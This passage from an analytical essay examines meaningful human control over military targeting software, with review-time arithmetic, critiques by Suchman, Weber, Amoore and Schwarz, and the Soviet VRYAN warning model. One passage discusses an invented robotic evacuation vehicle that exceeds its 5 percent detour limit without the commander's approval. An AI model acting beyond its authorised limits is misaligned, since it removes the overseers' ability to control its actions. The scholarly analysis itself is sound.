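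The tracing condition is also weaker than it looks, because one suitable person anywhere in the chain is enough to meet it. A distant engineer who fully understood the software and accepted responsibility for it would satisfy the condition, even if the officer who clicked understood nothing. Article 36's rule is stricter on this point because it requires information for both the operator and the planners of each attack.

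### Extending control to advice

Another approach is to ask what the human is there to do. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that even supporters of meaningful human control disagree about what it involves. They give the human in a weapon system three functions. The human should act as a fail-safe, for example by noticing that a supposed command post is a clinic. The human should also bear responsibility for the strike and act as a moral agent, so that someone who understands what killing means decides whether to kill.

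Human control can make someone responsible for a strike without helping to prevent mistakes. An officer who signs for a mistaken strike on a clinic bears responsibility even if she had no chance of noticing the mistake. Investigators can blame her, but her presence did nothing to protect the people in the clinic.

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) apply these functions to software that only advises. They argue that time pressure, too much information and incentives from superiors can prevent the final decision-maker from checking anything. They propose requiring decision-makers to be able to assess whether the software's perceptions are true, judge its recommendations carefully, estimate the real effects of acting on them and filter its advice. They adapted this requirement from one the ICRC proposed for autonomous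 weapons in 2021.

Their argument uses two scenarios in which time is scarce for different reasons. In nuclear early warning, time is inherently scarce because a missile usually arrives in less than 30 minutes. Supporters of AI hope that faster detection will give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that somebody must then verify the machine's alarm. Software that is accurate on average can still be wrong in a particular case, it may make mistakes that no human would, and its reasoning may be opaque. If it detects a launch three minutes sooner but its alarm takes five minutes longer to verify, leaders lose two minutes. This warning is sound, but it doesn't show that AI would leave leaders less time overall. They also have to verify alarms from older systems, so the effect depends on how much longer the new alarms take to check.

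In the second scenario, superiors create the shortage of time. In the Israeli army's reported use of targeting software in Gaza, for example, commanders allegedly pressed reviewers to keep up with the software. A commander can ease this shortage by assigning more reviewers or accepting fewer targets, whereas nobody can slow down a nuclear missile. The officer's target building will probably still be there tomorrow, although a list of strikes in 4, 12 and 20 minutes makes the decision look urgent. The urgency might be real if the target were a mobile launcher.

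Amoroso and colleagues recommend interfaces that slow down the most serious decisions, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training that teaches skepticism as well as procedure. They want a treaty or, failing that, national military manuals to require these measures. They offer no measurements of how well their recommendations work.

### Five checks on the officer's decision

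Taken together, the accounts suggest five checks that an inspector could apply to the officer's decision.

| Check | What the officer needs | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Evidence about the building that doesn't share the software's mistakes | Hide the label and score, and ask what she would conclude |
| Time | Long enough to examine that evidence | Log the minutes she spends on each target |
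| Real alternatives | Waiting, further surveillance and no strike, all as easy to choose as a strike | Count how often officers choose them |
| Authority to refuse | The power to reject a target without penalty | Slip known civilian buildings into an exercise and count the rejections |
| A record | A note of what she saw, what she checked and why she decided | Ask an outsider to reconstruct the decision from it |

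Independent information can come from sensors alone, as the pilot's case shows. But a written summary of the same drone video would add no independent information, even if it came from another office.

Neither Article 36 nor Horowitz and Scharre list time separately, but even sufficient information is useless to someone who can't read it before deciding. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports four common elements that Ekelhof (2019) and Eklund (2020) identified in existing definitions: training and clear information, a means to intervene, thorough testing and a framework of accountability. On this account, the power to intervene is meaningful only if the operator has enough time to understand the incoming information and decide.

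An officer with formal authority to refuse a nomination may still have reason not to use it. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an officer who overrides the software will personally take the blame if that turns out badly, whereas one who follows it can blame the machine. A commander who wants genuine review therefore has to protect officers whose refusals prove mistaken. The number of refusals is hard to interpret by itself, because reviewers who never refuse may be seeing excellent nominations or barely checking them. The exercise therefore needs to include buildings whose status the testers already know.

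The record contributes less to control than the other checks because it can't help the officer while she is deciding. But others can use it to find mistakes and correct them before the next strike. For this, it has to include the options on her screen and their order, because reviewers could learn from a log of clicks only that she approved.

The checks also depend on one another. An officer who is allowed to refuse a strike has no basis for deciding whether to do so if she knows nothing about the building. Even with excellent evidence, she may have to choose between a strike she doubts and a refusal she can't justify if she isn't allowed to wait.

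### The arithmetic of review time

Suppose the software nominates 1,000 targets a day and each one needs 20 minutes of review. That is about 333 hours of review a day, so the army needs 14 desks staffed around the clock. With eight-hour shifts, 14 desks require 42 people a day, before allowing for breaks and days off. If two people must review each target separately, the number doubles to 84.

In general, if N is the number of nominations a day, t the minutes of review for each and h the hours that each reviewer works:

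reviewers needed = (N × t) / (60 × h)

The 20 minutes are an assumption, and no legal rule specifies a number. A tank in an open field may need five minutes, while a building in a city may need more than an hour. If 800 easy cases take 5 minutes each and 200 hard ones take 80, the total is still 20,000 minutes. Reviewers could therefore average 20 minutes by giving each case the time it needs, or by spending 20 minutes on every case, including the hard ones that need 80.

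If an army increases its output without adding staff, it has less time to review each decision. US Army leaders have hoped for a thousand decisions an hour. Reviewing each one for 20 minutes would require 334 people working at once. The 20-person cell of the Scarlet Dragon exercises would have 72 seconds per decision. If the cell spent 20 minutes on each target, it could review 480 targets in an eight-hour shift.

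The fourteen desks also have little slack, with 336 hours available each day for 333 hours of work. If nominations rise by a tenth, the backlog grows by about 31 hours every day until somebody adds reviewers, drops nominations or shortens the review. Shortening the review is easiest because it needs no new staff and no decision to ignore a possible target.

Reviewers spend much of their time on false positives. In the example of the 10,000 sites, the software flagged 585, of which 90 were military. Reviewing each flagged site for 20 minutes takes 195 hours, or more than two hours for every real target. Armies can save time by first discarding obvious mistakes or by raising the threshold, though a higher threshold misses more real targets. Extra staff won't help if the evidence takes time to appear, for example when the only way to identify a building is to watch who goes in the next morning.

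### Limits set in advance

Some critics think this focus on the moment of approval is a mistake. Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, agrees that people should have meaningful control over every weapon they use, but denies that somebody must supervise the weapon while it attacks. A soldier who throws a grenade can't direct the fragments, but he controls the grenade because he knows how it works and decides where and when to throw it. Wood argues that people can likewise control an autonomous weapon by setting rules for where and how it operates. If an anti-tank weapon can't tell a tank from a bulldozer, its users can keep it away from building sites, limit its range and running time, and choose which sensors must agree before it fires.

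Wood calls the demand for direct control over individual attacks a "ban in disguise" that would also rule out widely accepted anti-missile defenses. This is somewhat unfair to Article 36, which allows one attack to include several target objects and discusses how limits on place and duration might keep such defenses under control. But he is right that an operator can exercise control before an attack begins.

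He also objects to tracking. A thermostat can't detect that a visitor has a medical condition and needs a warm room, yet its owner controls it. If the room is too cold, the owner has been careless but has not lost control. The example counts against the idea that the device itself must respond to moral reasons. It is weaker against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view, because they include people in the system, and an owner who remembers the visitor can respond by turning up the heat.

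Wood is much more worried about advisory software than about the autonomous weapons he defends. He distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems onto which a person offloads it. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon must think through the target, the bystanders and the possible failures beforehand, knowing they may be unable to recall it. The officer with the flagged building starts from the software's conclusion, which shapes all her later thinking. Wood argues that if she comes to trust the machine more than herself, she has no control even though she approves every strike.

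Wood acknowledges that somebody also sets the parameters of advisory software, but he sees a difference in kind because the human enters only after the software has made its recommendation. That difference seems to depend on how people work. A careless planner can launch an autonomous weapon without much thought, while the officer could write down her own assessment of the building before she sees the label. Wood says that design and training affect what kind of system advisory software becomes. His defense also assumes that users are competent and act in good faith, so it offers little reassurance about a commander who overestimates the software.

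Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They think control requires close supervision, which slows autonomous systems and relies on radio links that an enemy can jam. They propose extending mission command to machines. In this practice, which has roots in the Prussian army, a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the desired result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it.

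In their invented example, a robotic vehicle has to take an unconscious soldier to a hospital. It offers the commander a fast, exposed route, a partly covered one and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander examines how speed affects the risk of detection, picks the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must consult the commander about any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message to the commander fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour after the vehicle has already started it.

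Hepworth and colleagues regard this as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show. For an evacuation they may be right, since saving a life justifies two extra percentage points of travel time. The same behavior would be unacceptable if the limit were "do not strike if civilians may be inside", because approval after the strike would come too late. They also maintain that a system's use always follows from a chain of human decisions, so responsibility never disappears. The case of the engineers and the officer shows that such a chain can exist even when no one in it understands both the machine and their own responsibility.

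Still, their commander can adjust the priorities and see how the options change, which the officer cannot do. She would have more control if she could tell the software that nothing needs to happen before dawn and that harm to the neighbors matters most, and then get a different list.

### Who chooses the options

In *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, French and Lisa Lindsay (2022) think that producing options is the best use of AI in command. (She is not the Lindsay who wrote with Goldfarb.) People under stress often believe they have only two choices when there are more, and they overlook things in plain view. French and Lindsay cite an analysis of one minute of the 2005 killings at Haditha, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed Iraqi civilians. The Marines failed to notice, for example, that a car was riding too high to be full of explosives. Software could have pointed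 this out without telling them what to do, or reminded them of when their rules allowed them to fire.

French and Lindsay attach strict conditions to software that suggests courses of action to officers. It must never offer only one, because a single option becomes "the voice of authority". It may remind officers of the law, but they must interpret the law themselves and remain free to reject an option that is legal but wrong. French and Lindsay fear that people who stop making moral decisions will lose the skill, as sailors who rely on satellite navigation can forget how to steer by the stars. This argument also counts somewhat against their own proposal, because thinking of alternatives is a skill too, and officers who always receive a list will practice it less.

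The officer's screen shows three options, so it meets the rule against single options. But all three are strikes, so she can choose the weapon but not whether to attack. Requiring a minimum number of options can't prevent this. *Many roads lead to Rome*, a 2022 interview study of physicians' attitudes to clinical decision software, takes its title from a similar complaint, that the AI "only shows me one road".

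Suppose an experienced staff could think of 40 reasonable responses to the building, such as watching it, jamming its radios, warning the occupants or striking at night. If the software shows the officer three, it has already eliminated 37, and she eliminates only two by choosing one. She may be free to ask for others, but she can't deliberately reject an option that never occurs to her. Amoroso and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people tend to reason from the information in front of them as if there were no more.

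However, commanders have always depended on other people to narrow their choices. A general doesn't personally consider 40 plans, and staff officers have blind spots and favorites. If a commander who picks from a staff's three plans is in control, it would be odd to say she loses control when software produces the same three plans. The relevant difference is that she can ask a staff officer why there is no plan for waiting, and that officer is responsible for the answer. Software can also produce an explanation for an omission, but it can't take responsibility for it.

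Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an example in which a captain tells a visitor, Jim, to select one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to shoot all the prisoners if he refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm holds that responsibility for the threat lies with the captain, who designed the choice. An officer choosing from a computed list of options may face a choice that no single person designed. An engineer may have ranked the options by speed by default, a procurement office may have specified that the software should produce strikes, and waiting may be missing from the list although nobody decided to leave it out. The engineer and the procurement office can both truthfully say that the officer made the decision.

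An officer who chooses from a computed list of options can still have meaningful control under three conditions. The list must respond to relevant reasons, so that signs of a family in the building would move "wait" or "do not strike" to the top. Somebody who understands how the software generates options must accept responsibility for what it omits. The officer must have the time and staff to pursue options outside the list, as well as a button marked "other". If people have already established that a target is lawful and urgent, a computed choice between two munitions takes little control away from them, but they lose much more if the list also excludes delay.

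An army could measure part of this by asking officers who haven't seen the software's list to write down the response they would prefer in each of 100 randomly chosen cases, then checking how often the list includes it. If the preferred response were missing from 30 of the 100 lists, the software would be excluding options that competent people wanted. At 20 minutes a case, the test would take about 33 hours, a tenth of one day's review in the earlier example. It would need officers who don't normally use the software, since regular users may have learned to think only of the options it shows.

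## What critics of military prediction argue

Theories of human control focus on what an officer needs to judge a flagged building, and less on who defined "command post" or why someone with certain contacts belongs on a list. Another group of critics starts with those categories. Most of them work in political theory or in science and technology studies, which examines how scientists and engineers produce facts and machines in practice. They treat military prediction as technoscience, meaning they study the science and technology together with the institutions that fund and use them, as a single practice.

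### How the critics work

Much of the critics' evidence consists of documents. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, Suchman examines the memo that founded Project Maven, military definitions of "situational awareness" and an intelligence chief's article for unstated assumptions. In her part of *Re-Engaging Technoscience in and beyond Science and Technology Studies* (Allen, Prainsack and Suchman, 2025), she does the same with a Pentagon diagram of a plan to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces. Data enter at the left, software in the middle interprets them, and people act on the results at the right. The diagram omits the work of designing the sensors and choosing the categories.

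A summary diagram omits most details, so this omission alone is weak evidence. Other sources strengthen it because they have the same gap. Annotators sorted 150,000 images into 38 categories to train Maven's first models, but Suchman could not establish what the categories were. The Pentagon claimed that all 5,000 documents about Google's work on the project were exempt from disclosure.

Other critics do fieldwork. Louise Amoore, a political geographer, interviewed the designers of border-security software. Jon Lindsay wrote an ethnography of a special operations task force in Iraq in which he had served. According to Suchman, Lindsay found that the unit's targeting process reinforced its preference for raids and left it poorly informed about the people around it. Critics also draw on historical work, such as Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), to which Suchman's title refers.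 It traces how engineers and officers built up evidence that nuclear missiles would hit their targets, even though they could never test the missiles under realistic conditions.

Such methods can show which distinctions an institution makes and where it promises more than its evidence supports, but they can't produce an error rate. A close reading of doctrine also doesn't reveal how officers apply it, and the incidents critics pick for study are mostly disasters.

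### Suchman on accuracy and awareness

Suchman argues that officials confuse a missile's accuracy with the lawfulness of its target. A missile is accurate if it lands on the point that somebody chose, whether or not that point was a lawful target. In 2012 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that drones could hit a military objective precisely, and suggested that no earlier weapon had distinguished better between terrorists and innocent civilians. The first claim is about guidance, but the second depends on knowing who the people at the coordinates are, which better guidance doesn't help establish.

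Suchman responds to Brennan with figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism on American drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. Of 3,341 people killed, the Bureau lists 52 as high-profile targets, 534 as civilians and 190 as children. It lists the remaining 2,565, or 77 percent, only as "other". These figures undermine Brennan's confidence, because nobody can credibly claim to tell fighters from civilians without knowing which most of the dead were. But they don't give an error rate, since many of the "other" may have been low-ranking fighters. The strikes also predate Maven, so they can't support Suchman's further claim that automating the analysis "can only" make such operations worse.

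The same confusion can arise inside the software. Engineers measure a classifier against labels that people have attached to images, and they call these labels "ground truth". Suchman (2025), in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, contrasts this with the truth on the ground. One of Maven's reported labels was "ISIS pickup truck". Suppose annotators apply it to 100 trucks out of 1,000 because armed men are riding in them, and 40 of the 100 belong to village guards. A model that reproduces every label will get a perfect score, with no misses and no false positives, even though 40 percent of its flags are wrong. Further testing against the same labels will not reveal these errors. The detection and false-positive rates in the base-rate calculations are therefore only as reliable as the labels used to measure them.

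Suchman also criticizes the promise of total awareness. Military doctrine assumes that a "situation" exists independently of the observer, and that enough sensors and analysis will reveal it. Suchman quotes Letitia Long, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who in 2013 compared intelligence work to searching an ocean for an object that might be a fish. Whether a man is a threat, unlike whether an object is a fish, depends partly on who is looking and what they fear. Long's article also quotes a contractor's view that where friend and enemy look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible". According to Suchman, analysts then treat action as movement, and movement as change between video frames, which is what software can detect. A camera might show four men carrying something heavy into a courtyard at night. The analyst would see unusual activity, but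 couldn't tell from the footage that there is a wedding the next morning.

This critique is most convincing where fighters wear no uniform and live among civilians, and nearly all of Suchman's cases come from such wars. It's much less convincing for tanks. Annotators from opposing armies would agree on what a tank is, and a vehicle is a tank whether or not a drone is watching it. In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”*, a short piece for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Suchman mentions Ukrainian drones that recognize 64 types of Russian "military objects". If most of these are vehicles and guns, her doubts about categories hardly apply to them. Suchman, Follis and Weber (2017) state in *Tracking and Targeting* that they do not claim violence invents its targets from nothing.

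People also use bad categories when they work without software. Robert Work, who founded Project Maven, said the idea that AI would reduce misidentification was a "hypothesis" still to be proved, and that there was a moral duty to pursue it. Suchman calls this a leap of faith, because the software has to learn from the same flawed practices. But the hypothesis is testable, and some of the critics' own evidence makes it attractive. Suchman and colleagues describe an American helicopter crew over Baghdad in July 2007 who mistook two journalists' cameras for weapons and opened fire. When a van stopped to help a wounded man, the crew reported it as a black vehicle of a kind associated with insurgents and fired again. The van was blue, and its driver had two children with him.

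No algorithm supplied those categories. Software that could distinguish a camera from a grenade launcher might have saved the journalists. It would probably have done less to protect the family in the van, because by then the crew was pressing for permission to shoot and described what it saw in terms that supported the request.

Better data might also spare civilians whom nobody noticed. Azmat Khan of the New York Times analyzed more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths from air strikes between 2014 and early 2018. She found that the military had repeatedly failed to detect civilians before strikes and to investigate on the ground afterward. Suchman concludes from this that the problem was never a shortage of sensors or information. That seems only half right, because a crew that didn't know a family was in the house did lack information. The missing investigations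 fit her view better, since more sensors wouldn't make an army more willing to find out whom it had killed.

### Weber on lists that grow

Jutta Weber, a philosopher of technology at Paderborn University, is more interested in what happens to a name once it is in a database. Weber (2024), in *»Eine sorgfältig konstruierte Maschine der Gewalt«* ("A Carefully Constructed Machine of Violence"), starts from the criticism that American officials failed to "connect the dots" before the attacks of September 2001. Officials who fear missing another clue set wide search criteria, which bring in more records. More records yield more correlations, each of which can suggest another suspect. Officials also have an incentive to add names, although Weber says less about this, because they can expect an inquiry if they leave out a future attacker but may never hear about it if they add a harmless stranger.

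The search method speeds up the growth. Weber describes link analysis, in which contact with a suspect makes a person more suspicious, even if the two are relatives. Queries often extend two or three steps from the suspect. If everyone has 50 further contacts and none overlap, one suspect leads to 50 people at the first step, 2,500 at the second and 125,000 at the third. Real networks overlap heavily, so the true numbers are smaller, but the third step still includes many people who have never heard of the suspect.

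In this process, suspicion comes to look like knowledge. For example, a man phones his cousin, who is under surveillance, and the database records a link. Another analyst's query then returns him as an associate. His name may later reach a list like the Disposition Matrix, which the Obama administration used to match suspects with the means to capture or kill them. Someone reading his entry can't easily tell whether it began with a confession or a phone call. Weber wrote in the abstract of an earlier talk, *'Find, Fix, Finish'* (2016), that this mixture of human and computed steps makes targeting harder to trace.

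Weber's account conflicts with Hunter and Bowen's view that machines can't form hypotheses by abduction. She thinks data mining already automates a kind of abduction, and that this is the danger. The two views are less far apart than they seem, because Weber's concern is that software can generate endless possible connections and no one is willing to discard them.

Weber's numbers are less persuasive than the mechanism she describes. She notes that the US government's terrorist watchlist has doubled in six years to about two million people, and that 98 percent of the tens of thousands who complained about being on it were false positives. But people who complained are unlikely to resemble the rest of the list. Weber says officials had flagged them because their names resembled other people's, so the 98 percent reflects errors in matching travelers to entries and is little evidence of whether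 the entries themselves are justified. Her numbers also describe a watchlist, which is very different from a kill list.

It is also unclear whether databases are to blame for the accumulation of names. A police force with index cards and the same fear of leaving someone out would also accumulate names, though more slowly. Weber reports that President Trump abolished the Disposition Matrix and President Biden restored a modified version, so politicians can evidently override any momentum the technology has. They could also require an expiry date for each entry, or a second source before anyone adds a contact's contact. An army that did both would address much of Weber's argument without giving up the database.

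### Amoore on possible futures

Weber's suspects are accused of already belonging to a group, whereas Amoore (2011), in *Data derivatives*, examines software that flags people for what they might do. She studies Britain's e-Borders program, which scored travelers before they arrived. Its designers worked with rules that combine unrelated pieces of information. One of her examples is, roughly, to flag and detain any traveler who has been to Pakistan, stayed more than three months and flown on a ticket that somebody else paid for.

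None of these facts is incriminating, and the designers don't claim that one causes another. The combination produces the flag, and officials infer what the data leave out. Amoore compares the flag to a financial derivative, which traders can buy and sell without owning the underlying asset. A border guard can likewise act on a score without knowing anything about the person's life.

She then argues that such a flag is not a prediction in the usual sense because, unlike a forecast of rain, it can't be proved wrong by what happens. If a flagged traveler does nothing, it is still true that he might have. In *The Politics of Possibility*, Amoore traces this way of thinking to the fear of disasters so terrible that officials feel bound to act on them however improbable they are. So the traveler can't offer any fact in advance that would clear him. Even false alarms don't count against the system,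 because its designers use them to improve it. In one case, the software kept flagging people on routes from ski resorts because insurers were buying injured skiers one-way tickets at short notice, and the designers responded by adding flight routes to the rule.

That story can also be used against her argument. The designers must have known that the skiers were harmless, or they would have had no reason to change anything. Although no one can refute the claim that a particular traveler might be carrying drugs, a rule that flags thousands of travelers can be tested. Border officers could search flagged travelers and a random sample of others, and compare how often they find drugs. If the rates were equal, the rule would be useless for choosing whom to search.

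For very rare events, however, Amoore is right in practice. Suppose 100 million people cross a border in a year, ten of them are planning attacks, and a rule flags one traveler in a hundred. A rule that flagged travelers at random would catch one attacker every ten years on average. A rule ten times better would catch one a year on average, but it would catch none in about a third of years, so officials could hardly tell from a year without a catch which rule they had.

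The argument applies to only part of military prediction. It fits strikes on people whose pattern of life suggests that they may attack later much better than it fits the identification of a building as a command post, which someone can eventually check. Amoore's traveler can be questioned and go home, but a man killed because of what he might have done can't show that he wouldn't have done it, and the absence of an attack will make the strike look successful.

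### A test from policing

The one figure critics have that shows a forecasting system failing comes from policing. Suchman, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that armies don't publish the details needed to assess their predictions, so she cites an investigation of police software instead. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined software from Geolitica, formerly PredPol, in Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 1 percent of its predictions matched reported crimes.

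The reporters examined 23,631 predictions from February to December 2018, each for a type of crime, a place and a shift of just over eleven hours. They left out the few places that officers had visited, so that a patrol could not have deterred the crime. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime of the right type, a success rate of under half a percent overall and 0.1 percent for burglary.

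Part of this failure was inevitable, because the software issued about 80 predictions a day in a town that never reported more than 22 crimes in one day. Even if it had predicted every crime on the worst day, with one prediction for each, only about 28 percent of that day's predictions would have been right. Many crimes also go unreported, but doubling the success rate to allow for this would still leave it below 1 percent. More importantly, The Markup gives no success rate for places picked at random. If random picks had succeeded a tenth as often as the software's predictions, the software would have been informative but still nearly useless to a patrol officer.

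The Plainfield figure is relevant to military forecasts of where an enemy will strike, but not to classifications, such as Maven's recognition of a launcher. Even for forecasts, the comparison is rough. Burglars don't usually adapt to the police's software as an enemy adapts to an army's, so military forecasts could do worse. But an army may have drones over the district and intercepted orders, which Plainfield's police did not have.

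The Markup asked 38 police departments for patrol data, and only Plainfield supplied more than one day's worth. Plainfield's officers had largely ignored the prediction software, so it was possible to see what happened where nobody acted on a prediction. An army that acts on most of its forecasts would have to choose not to act on some of them to learn as much.

### Schwarz on the machine's pace

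Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, argues that working at the machine's pace weakens the moral judgment of the person at the screen. This could happen to the officer with three strike options. To treat the strike as a moral decision, she has to hesitate, imagine the people in the building and consider refusing. Software that presents the building as the next item in a queue gives her little occasion to do so. After some weeks, she may judge her work by how quickly the queue moves and come to see hesitation as a fault.

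This differs from automation bias, which leads people into errors. On Schwarz's view, something has gone wrong even if the officer approves a hundred targets and every one is lawful, because she has approved a hundred killings without fully deciding on any of them. The time pressure that Amoroso and colleagues describe would make this worse, but giving her more time might not fix it if she has already learned to see targets as items in a queue.

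A skeptic could reply that slower wars were hardly more thoughtful. Lindsay's essay in Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025), *Myth, Power, and Agency*, a forum article to which Schwarz also contributed, could support this reply. It discusses the *Iliad*, in which Achilles kills unarmed Trojans to avenge a friend. Human judgment in war includes rage and rivalry as well as mercy, and Lindsay expects AI to amplify these passions. If so, a calm officer with a well-designed screen might judge better than a frightened one at a checkpoint. Software might also slow her down, for example by asking for a written reason before each approval. Schwarz's main point still stands, though, because the poor judgment of enraged soldiers is no reason to give calm officers less time to judge.

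### Myths of military AI

The forum article argues that stories make military AI seem inevitable. In her contribution, Schwarz argues that technology executives who prophesy salvation or extinction gain authority to tell governments what to buy and fear. Raluca Csernatoni describes an "AI Empire" in which a few companies control the data, computing power and infrastructure that armies depend on.

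These essays show clearly who benefits from a belief, but they are weaker on whether the belief is true. A prediction can enrich the person who makes it and still be correct. Csernatoni treats forecasts of superintelligence as speculation that strengthens large companies, but the companies' interest doesn't settle whether the forecasts are right. Myth may help explain why so few people ask for an error rate, but it can't alone explain why tens of thousands of people use Maven.

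Marijn Hoijtink writes in her essay that armies and companies now describe Ukraine as a laboratory, and that an experiment in this sense can't fail because every bad result counts as a lesson for the next version. This claim is easier to check, since it would stop being true if an army stated beforehand what result would lead it to abandon a system, and then abandoned the system after getting that result. The situation she describes resembles Amoore's skiers, except that the tests take place in a war.

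Records could confirm or refute Hoijtink's charge and parts of the four main arguments. Other parts of those arguments concern what should count as a target.

| Critic | A claim that evidence could test | A question that evidence could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Suchman | Where fighters wear no uniform, software misidentifies people at least as often as analysts do | Whom may an army treat as a threat? |
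| Weber | Officials add names faster than they check or remove them | How much suspicion justifies putting a person on a kill list? |
| Amoore | Agencies keep rules that do no better than random selection | Can a merely possible attack justify force now? |
| Schwarz | Reviewers reject fewer unlawful targets as the pace rises | Is a lawful killing wrong if nobody really decided on it? |

Better software can't answer the questions in the last column. Even if it identified every bookkeeper of an armed group without a mistake, somebody would still have to decide whether bookkeepers are targets. The legal test of direct participation in hostilities settles part of this, but people have to interpret it, and an army that interprets it broadly can be wrong even when its data is perfect.

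### Does human control legitimize the system?

Some critics doubt that meaningful human control is a remedy. Weber notes that people used to discuss this technology as a danger that human control had to restrain. She argues that in Gaza, the Israeli army's assurances that lawyers review each target have made the technology look ethical. The reviewers may have little time, but their presence makes a larger campaign easier to defend. The objection applies even when review is careful. A conscientious reviewer checks whether a man fits the category of militant, and if that category is far too wide, the review makes the approval of wrong targets more convincing.

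In the forum article, Ingvild Bode adds that the word "control" suggests that only the person influences the machine, when the machine also shapes what the person notices and which skills they keep. Bode prefers to speak of human agency, which people and software share in practice. She still wants people to make decisions about force. She asks armies to state the person's job, such as correcting errors or answering for the result, and then to provide the authority, information and time to do it.

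The theories of control can partly answer the objection. Article 36 demands a reason for each suggested target, and a serious answer would include the definition of the target's category. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition would require the system to respond to the fact that a label covers village guards as well as militants. But most practical checks, including the five for the officer's decision, apply to one target at a time. To answer Weber, they would have to let a reviewer reject the category itself and require someone to withdraw it from the software while others examine the complaint.

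Better approval screens can't satisfy a critic who rejects the purpose of military prediction. Suchman wants governments to move money from algorithmic warfare to negotiated settlements and, eventually, to demilitarize. Yet she calls the principle of distinction a crucial resource for holding armies to account, although armies also cite it to defend their strikes. Critics and armies could use a standard of human control in the same two ways. Weber, who heads a German research network on autonomous weapons with "Meaningful Human Control" in its name, also leaves open whether and how the concept applies.

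An army's records should show whether the standard restrains the army or merely excuses its conduct. Reviewers who can only approve or reject individual targets will not change the criteria for the list, however many targets they reject. But if reviewers' complaints have led commanders to narrow a category or suspend a system during a campaign, even when doing so put the army at a disadvantage, the charge that the standard merely legitimizes the army's conduct is much weaker.

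## What archives and after-action reports show about computed warnings

Armed forces seldom publish records of how their people responded to a machine's warning, and the records that come out usually follow a disaster or a near miss. One of the fullest is about a computer model that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, built in the 1970s to warn of a surprise American nuclear attack. The main public account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The National Security Archive (2015), which collects declassified documents, published it after a twelve-year fight for its release.

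### The VRYAN model

The model was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It held 40,000 weighted elements, which reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labor pool and currency reserves. The program combined these inputs into one score for Soviet strength, with American strength fixed at 100. Its specialists considered a score of 60 safe, though they would have preferred 70, and anything below 40 dangerous. By 1984 the score was 45. The KGB reportedly sent the Politburo, the country's top leadership, a monthly report from the model.

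The Board does not give the formula, but a simplified version shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose there are only three elements, and the Soviet Union has 90 percent of the American level in missiles, 60 percent in steel and 20 percent in computers. With equal weights, the score is 57. If computers get two-thirds of the weight and missiles and steel get one-sixth each, the score drops to 38, below the danger line, although neither country has changed.

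Even a perfect score would have measured only relative strength. To turn the score into a warning, KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. The threshold of 40 was therefore a guess about American intentions. Budget data could not test that guess, and there were no past American nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union to learn from. The United States had also refrained from attacking between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons.

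The Board suspected the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. The Board could not establish how far the scores influenced them, and it found no military plans tied to the model. One passage mentions a preemptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors blacked out the words before it, so a reader can't tell who expected this or why.

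The date the model went into use is also disputed. According to the Board, the KGB began using it in 1979. A more recent reading of East German files suggests that experiments with computers only began that year, and that the system was not operational until 1984. A memorandum by the Stasi (1984), the East German security service, records talks in August 1984 about a new KGB system for detecting preparations for a first strike. This fits the later date, though the new system could have replaced an earlier one.

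### Indicators that confirmed themselves

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that Washington was actively preparing for war and made finding signs of an attack their first priority. From then on, the name VRYAN also referred to this worldwide search. Moscow wanted information about President Reagan's airborne command post, flows of gold on Wall Street, and movements of jewelry and rare paintings. According to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a KGB catalogue from 1984–85 lists 292 indicators, including some about the White House parking lot.

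A list of 292 indicators produces alarm even when no enemy is preparing an attack. Suppose each indicator has a 2 percent chance of looking suspicious for an innocent reason in any two-week period, independently of the others. On average, about six will look suspicious in each period, and fewer than 3 in 1,000 periods will have none. An analyst who doesn't know how many indicators look suspicious in normal times can't tell whether six is a lot.

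Moscow made matters worse in February 1983 by ordering KGB offices in NATO countries to report on the subject every two weeks, whether or not they had anything new. None of the political officers who worked on it in London believed an attack was imminent, but the office sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters. Two of the officers came to think the office was partly to blame for Moscow's mistake. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer there who later defected to Britain, described a vicious circle in which officers sent alarming reports they doubted and Moscow responded by demanding more. The Board withholds its source for the London story. That source may well have been Gordievsky, so the two accounts should probably count as one.

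Andropov also pressed the Czechoslovak service to join the search. If officers in Prague and London both reported ominous signs, headquarters could mistake this for independent confirmation, although both were responding to the same order. Similar feedback occurs when an army's records distort its next model, but the London officers knew that their reports were misleading. Those reports more likely influenced the leaders directly than lowered the model's score, since the inputs that the Board describes are mostly economic and military statistics.

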